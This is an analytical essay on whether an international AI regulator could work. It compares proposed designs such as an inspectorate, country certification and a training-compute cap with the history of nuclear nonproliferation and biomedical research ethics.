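# Could a Global Regulator for AI Work? The Evidence from Nuclear Nonproliferation and Biomedical Ethics

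## The proposal, the two precedents and what success would mean

A global AI regulator is an international body that would set rules for advanced artificial intelligence and check whether states or companies follow them. None exists as of December 2026. Most people who want one cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as the model. The IAEA promotes civil nuclear technology and inspects it to make sure nobody diverts it to weapons. Whether it is a good model depends on what nuclear controls achieved and why. Medicine and biology offer a second precedent. Doctors, scientists and legislators have tried for decades to restrain certain kinds of research in those fields, using quite different means.

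The proposal in its current form dates from May 2023, when OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). In this short post, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI dramatically more capable than even human-level systems. The body would have authority over any project above some threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute (the computing work used to train or run a model). Smaller models would be exempt. The body could inspect systems, require audits, test systems against safety standards and restrict their deployment. They hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make this feasible. They suggested that companies start by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily and that individual countries follow. They named no penalty for a company or state that refused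 to cooperate.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took up the idea within weeks. In *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (Guterres, 2023), delivered on 12 June, he cited the scientists who rank the danger from AI with that of nuclear war. He told reporters the same day that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one, according to TRT World. In July, in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, he named the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as models alongside the IAEA. The climate panel assesses scientific research and does not carry out inspections, so support for "an IAEA for AI" can mean support for quite different kinds of body.

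The idea returned in 2026. In February, Altman told a summit in New Delhi that a body similar to the IAEA could coordinate regulation (AFP, *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation*, 2026). In September, the leaders of Finland and Norway asked UN members to explore an institution that would set standards and enable verification (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). In November, Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

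### Treaties, agencies and soft law

A treaty is a written agreement that legally binds only the states that join it, and many treaties let members leave. The best-known nuclear example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

An international agency is a standing organisation with a staff, a budget and whatever powers its member states have given it. Treaties and agencies often go together, but one can exist without the other. The IAEA opened in 1957, more than a decade before the NPT existed, and the treaty later gave the agency much of its inspection work. Proposals for AI also differ in whether they call for a treaty or an agency. The signatories of a 2025 open letter, including the physics Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, asked for an international agreement on clear and verifiable red lines, according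 to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter*. Such an agreement would be a treaty or something close to one, but the request leaves open who would verify compliance.

Soft law consists of declarations, codes and guidelines that are not legally binding but may still shape what people do. A good deal of it already exists for AI, including a recommendation on the ethics of AI that states agreed in 2021 through UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture body. Governments agree to soft law more readily because it commits them to less. The United States endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit while opposing formal global governance of AI. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interpreted this combination as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation.

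A voluntary code has a better chance where the people under it would lose funding or standing among colleagues by ignoring it. The objection that voluntary rules do not work on those who most need them is stronger for social media, where companies profit from the conduct in question. When Guterres proposed a UN code of conduct for digital platforms, the campaigner Heidi Beirich said that voluntary codes had already failed to rein in hate and falsehood online, and that the remedy was legislation, which the UN cannot pass (*UN chief terrified of AI becoming a 'monster' of hate and lies*, Lederer, 2023). National legislatures can, however, later turn a voluntary principle into binding law.

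"Regulation" is also a loose word, covering at least four jobs: setting standards, inspection, licensing and punishment. For a restaurant, somebody writes the hygiene code and a health officer inspects the kitchen. In many places the owner also needs a license before serving the first meal, which lets the authority stop the activity before any harm occurs and puts the burden of proof on the applicant. Punishment means fining the owner or closing the kitchen. One office may do all four jobs in a town, but international bodies rarely do. The IAEA publishes safety standards and sends inspectors, while national authorities license reactors and governments decide what to do about a state that cheats. OpenAI's 2023 list is strong on inspection and testing, has a partial equivalent of licensing in the power to restrict deployment, and does not include punishment.

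### Why nuclear control and biomedical ethics

Nuclear control mostly governs states, while biomedical ethics mostly governs researchers. Nuclear rules are a matter of national security. They aim to stop governments from building weapons, and inspectors check uranium and plutonium, which they can weigh, seal and count. Biomedical rules protect people who take part in studies, and they forbid or restrict acts such as creating a child by cloning. Professional bodies and national legislatures wrote most of these rules. A committee at a hospital or university, usually called an ethics review board, must approve a study on people before it begins, but no international inspector checks whether the researchers follow the approved plan.

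Nuclear control has an international inspectorate but no global licensing office, while biomedical research has a local system much like licensing but almost no international inspection.

AI shares features with both nuclear technology and biomedical research. Governments treat it as a strategic asset, and it runs on physical chips. But companies and their researchers do most of the development, and the finished product is a computer file. Guterres gave the Security Council three reasons why governing AI would be hard: powerful models were already in public hands, AI tools can move around the world "leaving very little trace", and private firms lead the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. The role of private firms is the main reason to look beyond the nuclear record. Rules made for governments with secret weapons programmes may be a poor guide to regulating commercial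 firms, and the history of research ethics is largely about changing how professionals behave.

Both contrasts can be overstated. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, warns against several of the usual ones. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she argues that most nuclear proliferation crises centered on a dispute about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay, and that negotiators had to draw it. She is answering critics of the comparison, who often argue that nuclear technology has a clear line and AI has none. She also finds it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought they could not stop it. President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal for an atomic agency had mixed motives, including a wish to make nuclear technology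 respectable despite its risks. States finally adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not the most foolproof ones on offer.

By her chronology, twelve years passed between the first atomic bombs and the opening of the IAEA. An AI regulator might have to be set up faster, since Altman and his co-authors thought it conceivable in 2023 that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years.

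### What the nuclear comparison can teach

Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University surveyed the research on this question in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). She searched two large academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, using nuclear terms such as "arms control" and "IAEA" together with "artificial intelligence". She then read titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. She included 43 works whose main purpose was to improve understanding of AI risks or governance and which explicitly drew on the nuclear domain, defined broadly enough to include the Cold War.

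She sorted them into four problem areas. Some researchers study the early years of a transformative technology, such as the period from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first bomb test in 1945. Others study rivalry between states and the risk of war. A third group works on international institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is often proposed as a model and often criticised. Critics point to its past trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software, the speed of AI development and the absence of any shared alarm about AI like the one that followed Hiroshima. The fourth area, which is newer and more optimistic, is safety regulation inside a single country, where the useful comparison is with the licensing and oversight of nuclear power stations.

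Hatz's central finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. She identifies three uses.

Researchers have drawn both concepts and warnings for AI from the nuclear precedent. Stafford and colleagues (2022), for example, combined the logic of a nuclear arms race with that of a patent race to model competition in AI, and found that investment in safety can raise the total risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Ord (2022) showed that Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work in the belief that secrecy will keep rivals far behind. The precedent also widens the range of options that people will discuss. American officials proposed in 1946 that an international authority should take over all dangerous nuclear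 activity, and Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) have revived the idea for AI.

This is a sensible answer to critics who dismiss the comparison because uranium is not software, but only a partial one. Hatz left out works that made no recommendation for AI, and works that discussed the comparison without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory. Both exclusions suit her purpose of collecting lessons, but they would probably have ruled out a paper arguing only that the comparison misleads, so the 43 works overrepresent people who found some use for it. The three uses also differ in strength as evidence. One can check whether a warning from history is right. The fact that serious people once proposed international ownership of atomic energy shows that such a proposal is thinkable, but not that it would work, and the 1946 proposal failed.

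Hatz reports Ord's observation that history offers no direct counterfactuals. Nobody can rerun the years since 1945 without the IAEA and count the nuclear powers at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) add that the early attempt at international control is a single case, and that the surviving record may be biased. A single case is weak evidence of how often something works. If international control of a dangerous technology succeeded one time in five, an observer with only one case would still have a 20% chance of seeing a success, and might well conclude that the method is reliable.

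Biomedical ethics adds a second case and, more usefully, a different mechanism. If a rule held in both fields for the same reason, that reason is more likely to matter for AI. Two cases are too few for a reliable sample, and these two come to mind partly because they are famous. But they can show how a regime works or breaks down at each step, which is more informative than judging only whether the whole regime succeeded or failed.

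### Four tests

"Did it work?" is too coarse a question to put to a regime with several moving parts. Four narrower ones are easier to answer.

Reach is whether those who matter take part. If forty rowing boats in a fishing village agree to limit their catch but the village's two trawlers do not, participation is above 95% and the fish stocks are no better off. The number of members is therefore a poor measure of reach, especially for AI, because a few companies in a few countries build the frontier models, those at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. When leaders of more than 20 countries urged binding safety measures in September 2026, China and the United States did not endorse the idea, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026).

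Detection means finding a breach before the cheat can finish the job, with enough time left for others to react. A shop that counts its till once a year may discover a theft only after the cashier has left town. An inspection schedule that is adequate for a slow process may therefore be useless for a fast one.

Consequence is whether a breach costs the offender more than it gains. Say a garage charges 20 euros a day, the fine for parking illegally is 60 euros, and a warden comes by one day in six. The average cost of parking illegally is 10 euros, so a driver who thinks only about money will do it every day and treat the fine as a cheap parking fee. In general a breach pays when

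*gain > probability of being caught × penalty.*

Doubling either the fine or the patrols would bring the driver to the break-even point. Within limits, a higher chance of detection can therefore make up for a smaller penalty, and vice versa, but neither deters anyone if the other is zero. The formula also shows why rules are hard to enforce when breaking them brings a large gain. A government that expects a decisive military advantage from breaking a rule will accept penalties that would ruin a company.

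Effect is whether conduct would have been different without the regime, and it is the hardest of the four to establish. High compliance is weak evidence of it, because a treaty can have perfect compliance and no effect if the only states that join never wanted the weapon. A case in which a government or laboratory wanted to go ahead, had the means and stopped because of the rule is much better evidence. A rule with weak inspection and light penalties, however, may still change conduct a good deal if the people under it come to think of the forbidden act as something their profession does not do. Defenders of biomedical ethics make roughly that claim.

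## What the proposed AI bodies would do

The main designs for an AI regulator are an international inspectorate, a scheme that certifies countries, a treaty that caps model training, a single joint project, and several bodies that share the work. Most of the detailed proposals, unlike OpenAI's 2023 post, include a penalty for breaking the rules.

Most of the proposed bodies would set limits based on the number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations or FLOP, used to train a model. More training tends to produce a more capable model. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, or ten thousand times as many. Regulators would prefer to set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so the designers use FLOP as a stand-in. Their proposed thresholds range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

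### An inspectorate with a chip embargo behind it

Belfield's (2024) proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is the closest to the nuclear system. It begins with national regulators. A company planning a training run above about 10²⁶ FLOP would notify its own government. As the rules tightened, it would also have to submit a risk assessment and wait for approval. Auditors would check how its data centres were used, and outside testers would examine the model before release.

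An International AI Agency would then turn these national rules into common standards and check that companies and their computing facilities met them. It would start with remote monitoring and introduce on-site inspection last. Belfield points out that the IAEA settled its own model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after it opened. Like the IAEA, the new agency would also promote the technology and share its benefits.

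Enforcement would fall to a separate Secure Chips Agreement, since the agency could not punish anyone. Members of the agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. The model is Article III of the NPT, which restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to states outside IAEA safeguards. States could ignore the agency's standards without penalty if the agreement did not exist. The agency is also needed because chip exporters would otherwise have to decide for themselves who had complied, and a state they disliked could reasonably call their decision political.

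Chips are a promising point of control because so few firms produce them. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good that nuclear exporters control. New generations of chips also arrive so quickly that a stockpile soon loses its value. But an embargo rewards smugglers and gives the excluded states a reason to build their own chip industry or find training methods that need fewer chips. It would also divide the world into states that are allowed to have the technology and states that are not, an old complaint about the NPT.

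Some critics reject the model because they think the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies, citing Maas and Villalobos (2023), that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and watching for breaches. Membership is a harder problem for the AI version. Belfield expects an agency of US allies to be more likely than one that includes China, partly because China objects to the American chip controls on which the scheme would build. An inspectorate that never visited one of the two leading AI powers would have poor reach, even with good inspectors. Unlike the present controls, though, the scheme would give China a way to buy advanced chips again.

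### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would audit governments rather than inspect most companies directly. To be certified, a state would need laws that met the common standard and a regulator able to enforce them.

Under the proposal, that regulator would issue three kinds of licence. One would cover any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the developer would have to describe the data, hardware and training procedure in advance. A second would cover AI companies above a certain size, measured in compute. The third would cover data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips, whose operators could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. A small state without the staff to do this could ask the international body to monitor its companies.

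The idea comes from three existing organisations. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency that sets minimum standards for air safety, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and airports, and publishes the results. It cannot ground an aircraft, but destination countries can keep out airlines from states that fall short. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a state's oversight falls below ICAO standards, it can bar that state's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related rules. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) does similar work for shipping. It audits states, and other countries may then detain a failing state's ships in port or turn them away. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up to fight money laundering, judges whether a state has adopted its 40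 recommendations and whether the authorities enforce them. It places weak performers on a "grey" or "black" list.

In all three fields, the international body makes the judgment and national governments impose the penalty. For AI, certified countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country. They could also stop selling chips to that country.

Punishing a treaty violator normally burdens the government that does it, so each government hopes that another will act. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that every member has already written them into its own law. The penalty then applies by default, and a government that wants to spare a violator has to change the rules. One weakness is that if a single large market left, others might follow.

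Trager and colleagues cite improvements under the bodies that the proposal copies. They report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, and that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Neither figure isolates the effect of the organisation. Aircraft and navigation improved greatly over those 75 years, and a count of compliant countries does not measure how much money criminals still launder, which Trager and colleagues concede is hard to assess. A 2022 study of treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which they also cite, provides better support. It found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but that those enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to succeed.

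Leaving inspection to national regulators also protects secrets. An international inspector who learned how a leading company trains its models could take the method back to their own country. But it also means that no one from outside the country examines the models. A government could show auditors sound rules and a well-staffed regulator, yet enforce the rules leniently on a company it favoured. Auditing results as well as laws, as the FATF does, would reduce this risk but not remove it.

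The scheme also exempts military and intelligence projects. Trager and colleagues defend this by arguing that private companies build most of the leading models and that arms control is slow and often fails. But a state could avoid regulation of its most dangerous work by moving it to the defence ministry.

### A cap on training

The strictest design would stop frontier training altogether. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes superintelligence built with present methods could cause human extinction. They want a halt that could last decades, until researchers know how to build such systems safely.

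The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to disclose its code and data and use only techniques on an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. The 10²⁴ limit is well below the frontier of 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already exceeded the limit by the middle of that year. People could keep using those models, but further training of them would be capped at 10²³ FLOP.

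A rule on hardware would support the rule on training. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 running at full speed need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. A developer who stayed just under the hardware limit could therefore still break the training limit, but only very slowly.

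Better training methods would weaken both limits. The compute needed for a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would need permission to train it. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no way to make the cap last without it.

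The United States and China would run the treaty through an executive council, which could admit other members later. If a state broke the rules, the council could demand extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. Any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could also act alone. As a last resort, it could sabotage the project with a cyberattack or bomb the data centre. A state that left the treaty would have to give up or disable its large clusters, and would remain a legitimate target if it resumed the work.

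Every council member would have to consent to a challenge inspection, meaning a visit to a suspected secret site. While the council had only two members, either could veto a visit to its own territory, and the other would then have to rely on its intelligence services and the threat of force. Scher and colleagues describe deterrence as core to the treaty's effectiveness, so their design does not really offer an alternative to deterrence between the two states that matter most.

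It also depends on a technical judgement from August 2025 that using existing models for research could not do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. If that is no longer true, inspectors would have to monitor how people use finished models as well as how they train new ones. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring use to be much harder.

A related plan would shift some enforcement from inspectors to the chips themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) favours chips that stop after a set number of operations or need a valid licence to run. It compares these controls to payroll tax, which employers withhold before workers can evade it. The paper acknowledges that much of the hardware is not ready.

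### One training run under three regimes

Suppose a company in Canada wants to train a new model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its data centre has 100,000 H100s, so training will take about five months at a realistic working rate.

Under Belfield's inspectorate, the run is legal but monitored. The company sends its plans and risk assessment to the Canadian regulator and waits for approval. During the run, the international agency checks the data centre's usage reports and may eventually send an inspector to check the monitoring equipment for tampering. If the company hides part of the work, Canada should halt the run and punish the company. If Canada fails to act, the other members stop selling it advanced chips. By then the company already owns the 100,000 chips it needs, so the embargo threatens only its next model, unless the chips themselves require a renewable licence.

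Certification would require three Canadian licences for the same project, one each for the model, the company and the data centre. International auditors would visit the regulator in Ottawa to check whether it has the legal powers and engineers to do its job, but no foreign official would need to enter the data centre. If the regulator failed the audit, Canada would lose its certificate. The company that caused the problem might then lose export markets, and so might a Canadian carmaker that uses domestic AI in its designs. This would hurt firms that did nothing wrong, but it would also give them a reason to lobby for a competent regulator.

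The draft superintelligence treaty would forbid the run, which is 500 times the limit. The data centre would already be registered and continuously monitored, and the company could use it to serve existing models to customers. The company could also apply to do a training run a thousand times smaller, at 5 × 10²³ FLOP, with an American and a Chinese inspector on site. If it started the big run anyway and Canada refused to stop it, the response could escalate from sanctions to an attack on the data centre.

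### A joint project or a division of labour

Another approach is to let one international project do the most dangerous work and forbid everyone else to attempt it. The 1946 American plan for atomic energy took this approach. In its pure form, such a monopoly amounts to a training cap with one authorised exception, and someone must still find and stop rival projects. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project as a possible condition for eventually lifting their ban.

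Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies, which would be less than a monopoly. They would share the cost of data centres, which might reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and gradually merge their separate frontier projects into a joint effort. China would stay outside. Belfield thinks the plan is closer to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs of a technology with military uses, than to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Such schemes are often called a "CERN for AI". The F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

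Belfield ranks the partnership against a purely private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. The partnership comes first on five, including safety and peacefulness, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgement, and the one for peacefulness is doubtful because Belfield also recommends the partnership for its potential to keep a clear lead over any Chinese project, which might not reassure Beijing.

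*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) identifies the jobs that need doing and matches them to four kinds of organisation. A scientific commission would assess risks and opportunities, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. A governance organisation would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A third body would give poorer countries access to advanced AI, and a fourth would bring researchers together to work on safety.

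The argument for separating science from rule-making is that governments will fight over the findings. Scientists who also wrote binding rules would come under pressure to reach findings that supported the rules their governments wanted. Ho and colleagues do not insist on separating standards from inspection. Their governance organisation might handle both, though they say the functions could be divided differently. They also acknowledge weaknesses in their proposals, including that a safety laboratory might struggle to get access to companies' models and could draw scarce researchers away from those companies.

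| Design | Who is regulated | What is banned or licensed | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate (Belfield) | Companies and data centres, through their states | Approval for runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP | National regulators and an international agency | National penalties; loss of advanced chips for the state |
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | States; their regulators handle companies | Licences for civilian models above about 10²⁴ FLOP, AI companies and data centres | National regulators, audited by an international body | Loss of trade in AI products and chips |
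| Training cap (Scher and colleagues) | States and everyone within their borders | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval above 10²²; some research restricted | American and Chinese inspectors, a technical body, national intelligence services | Sanctions, surrender of hardware, sabotage or military force |
| Single project | Everyone outside the project | Dangerous work anywhere else, in the pure form; no such ban in Belfield's allied version | Member governments inside; outside, an inspectorate that the project would still need | Depends on the treaty that creates the monopoly |
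| Separate bodies (Ho and colleagues) | Mainly states, with companies following the standards | Whatever the standards body and national laws require | Anything from self-reporting to inspection | Possible loss of market access, AI technology or compute |

### One body or several

One objection to a single powerful regulator is that it would be slow. Ho and colleagues note that international standard-setting usually is. Each additional member brings another set of interests to reconcile, and a frontier model may be obsolete by the time talks end. The draft superintelligence treaty partly addresses this by letting its director-general change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would last thirty days, after which the council would have to agree to it.

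The same regulator might also fall under the influence of the companies it regulates, which political scientists call capture. The risk is high in AI because most people who can write technical standards for frontier models work for a handful of companies. Trager and colleagues say that any new body will need that expertise, and two of the twelve people who wrote their proposal worked at Microsoft. States can also capture a regulator, by using its inspections to learn a rival's secrets. One protection is to divide the votes. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gives equal voting power to environmental, social and economic members so that the industry cannot outvote the rest.

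Defenders of a single regime reply that a fragmented one would leave gaps. A country outside the rules could become what Belfield calls a compute haven, attracting AI developers as a tax haven attracts money. A company might also spread one project over several countries. Scher and colleagues describe a firm in one country that hires an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third. Each government might assume that another would handle the matter. Their draft therefore makes every state responsible for stopping its own part of the work.

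The reply is strong against a patchwork of regional regulators, because a developer can choose the most lenient one. It is weaker against bodies that divide the work by task. A climate-style scientific panel and a separate inspectorate can both cover the whole world, so a developer can't avoid either by moving. The risk with this arrangement is that inspectors report a breach and the governments that are supposed to act on it each wait for another to go first. An automatic trade penalty is meant to prevent that, whereas a referral to the UN Security Council leaves the decision open to a veto.

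## Why states accepted nuclear controls and what AI could offer them

All of these bodies need members, and joining means giving something up. Governments faced that choice over nuclear technology twice in a generation. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international ownership. After 1968 almost every state accepted a treaty that let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the rest promised never to build any.

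### Why the 1946 plan failed

The plan began as a report to the US State Department by a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. It is known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after the two officials who chaired the committee above them. The consultants believed inspection would not be enough, so they proposed a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry.

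According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the authority would have owned every mine, refinery and plant that produced bomb material, along with its own reactors and research centres, and only it could have studied atomic weapons. Countries could still have run power stations, under licence and inspection, on fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it useless for bombs. (The consultants were wrong to think this was possible, as no such treatment exists.) The authority would also have spread its plants across several countries so that, if the system collapsed and each government seized the plants on its soil, no country would have gained a large advantage.

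Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan at the UN in June 1946, changed several of its terms. In his version, private companies would keep the mining and refining. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

The order of the steps was a bigger problem for Moscow. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal version, both countries would disclose information about their facilities and then hand them over in stages. The United States would give up its bombs last, and the report set no date for it to stop making more. Baruch's version opened with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States revealed nothing comparable at that stage. Washington could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then abandoned the process with its arsenal intact. Truman's commerce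 secretary, Henry Wallace, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and that the plan asked it to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and each country would punish violations under its own law. Since only the United States had any bombs, this proposal was equally one-sided. The American plan won ten votes that December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

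Zaidi and Dafoe find several reasons for the failure, more than enough to explain it. Inspectors would have identified Soviet targets for an American attack. Many UN members were American allies, and a physicist advising the Soviet delegation predicted that any control body would really be an American one. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Support in Washington was also weak. By mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda, and many officials expected the American monopoly to last for years, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

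Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan, although they warn that historians know much less about the Soviet side. When only one of two countries has the weapon, almost any sequence of steps leaves one of them exposed in the meantime. They think rough equality in both nuclear and conventional forces would have made a symmetrical deal easier to find. The superpowers came much closer to equality in the 1960s.

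### The bargain that most states accepted

President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953 was more modest. It offered other countries help with civil nuclear technology through a new agency, the future IAEA, without requiring anyone to give up a whole arsenal. Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, credit the initiative with laying the groundwork for later controls and note that the agency's work extends to medicine and agriculture. Technical help is still the main attraction for most governments, according to Carl Robichaud, a nuclear specialist at the funder Longview Philanthropy, who told CyberScoop in 2023 that "they're in it for the carrots" (*Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*).

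The NPT turned the offer into an exchange. In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to give bombs to anyone or help others make them. In Article II, all other members promise not to acquire or build them. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Article III obliges the other members to accept IAEA safeguards, which include accounting for and inspecting their nuclear material.

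In return, Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits those who have it to share it. Article V promised cheap access to the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers then hoped to use to dig canals and harbours. Article VI commits members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Article X allows a state to leave on three months' notice.

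*The NPT at 50* (Kutchesfahani, 2018) recounts that the states without nuclear weapons pressed throughout the talks for guarantees against nuclear attack, but the treaty contains none. India and Sweden wanted to tie the deal to measures such as a freeze on weapons production. The superpowers refused, and the "good faith" wording was a Mexican compromise with no deadline or way to check compliance. Argentina's ambassador called the result "the disarmament of the disarmed". Even so, by 2018 some 190 states had signed, 185 of them as states without nuclear weapons.

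### Why the superpowers wanted the same thing

The United States had not always put nonproliferation first. In the late 1950s it shared some nuclear weapons and knowledge with its NATO allies to strengthen them against the Soviet Union. Within a decade the two superpowers were drafting a treaty together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even to their own allies.

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, attribute the change to experience with allies. France became a much more difficult member of NATO after it got the bomb, and China's quarrel with the Soviet Union deepened. Both superpowers concluded that a nuclear ally was harder to control. But neither wanted to police the world alone, because this was expensive and a superpower that restrained its own allies could lose out if its rival armed others. They therefore colluded, and each put pressure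 on states that resisted. This was feasible because most states were willing to comply if others did, which left few to coerce.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti is unconvinced. In a review in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), he argues that the decisive change was the Soviet Union's new ability to strike the United States. Once a war in Europe could destroy American cities, sharing weapons with allies became too dangerous. He also thinks that Moscow worried mainly about a West German bomb and much less about China.

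The two explanations are compatible, since an ally's bomb is more alarming when the ally's war could become a nuclear one. But they suggest different conditions for an AI agreement. If Nuti is right, the United States and China would probably have to feel vulnerable to each other's AI before they cooperated to limit it. On Coe and Vaynman's account, a bad experience with an ally's powerful AI might be enough. Neither condition is permanent, and the Quincy Institute's January 2026 brief *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that renewed rivalry is eroding the cooperation behind the nuclear regime.

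### Who joined and who stayed out

Superpower agreement does not explain why Mexico signed the treaty early and India never did. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (2008) models the choice as a game between two local rivals. If only one state builds the bomb, it pays a cost *c* and gains influence *z*, while its rival loses *z*. If both build, each pays *c* and neither gains influence. The superpowers offer a reward *a* for joining the treaty and threaten a penalty *d* for staying out.

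Suppose the rival does not build. Joining is then worth *a*, and staying out to build is worth *z − c − d*. If the rival does build, joining is worth *a − z* and building is worth *−c − d*. In both cases, a state that intends to keep its promise does at least as well by joining when

*a + d ≥ z − c.*

The reward and the penalty together must match what the state would gain from the bomb, after paying for it. (Verdier deals separately with states that join and then cheat.)

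This explains why the superpowers used side deals as well as a treaty. Suppose that the net gain from a bomb is 1 for one country, 4 for another and 20 for a third, and that the superpowers rely on rewards alone. To get all three to join a treaty with the same terms for everyone, the superpowers would have to offer each country 20, or 60 in total. They could instead offer a treaty worth 1 to each member and give the second country an extra 3. The rewards would then total only 5, but the third country would stay out.

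Verdier puts Mexico, Peru and Senegal among the countries that needed little persuasion. South Korea needed much more. When it planned to buy a French plant for separating plutonium in the 1970s, the United States threatened to cut off fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction, and promised to keep American troops in South Korea. *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter, 2010) describes a statistical study by Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar that supports the general pattern. The study covered 1968 to 2000 and found that states joined the NPT sooner if they had few enemies or would have struggled to build a bomb.

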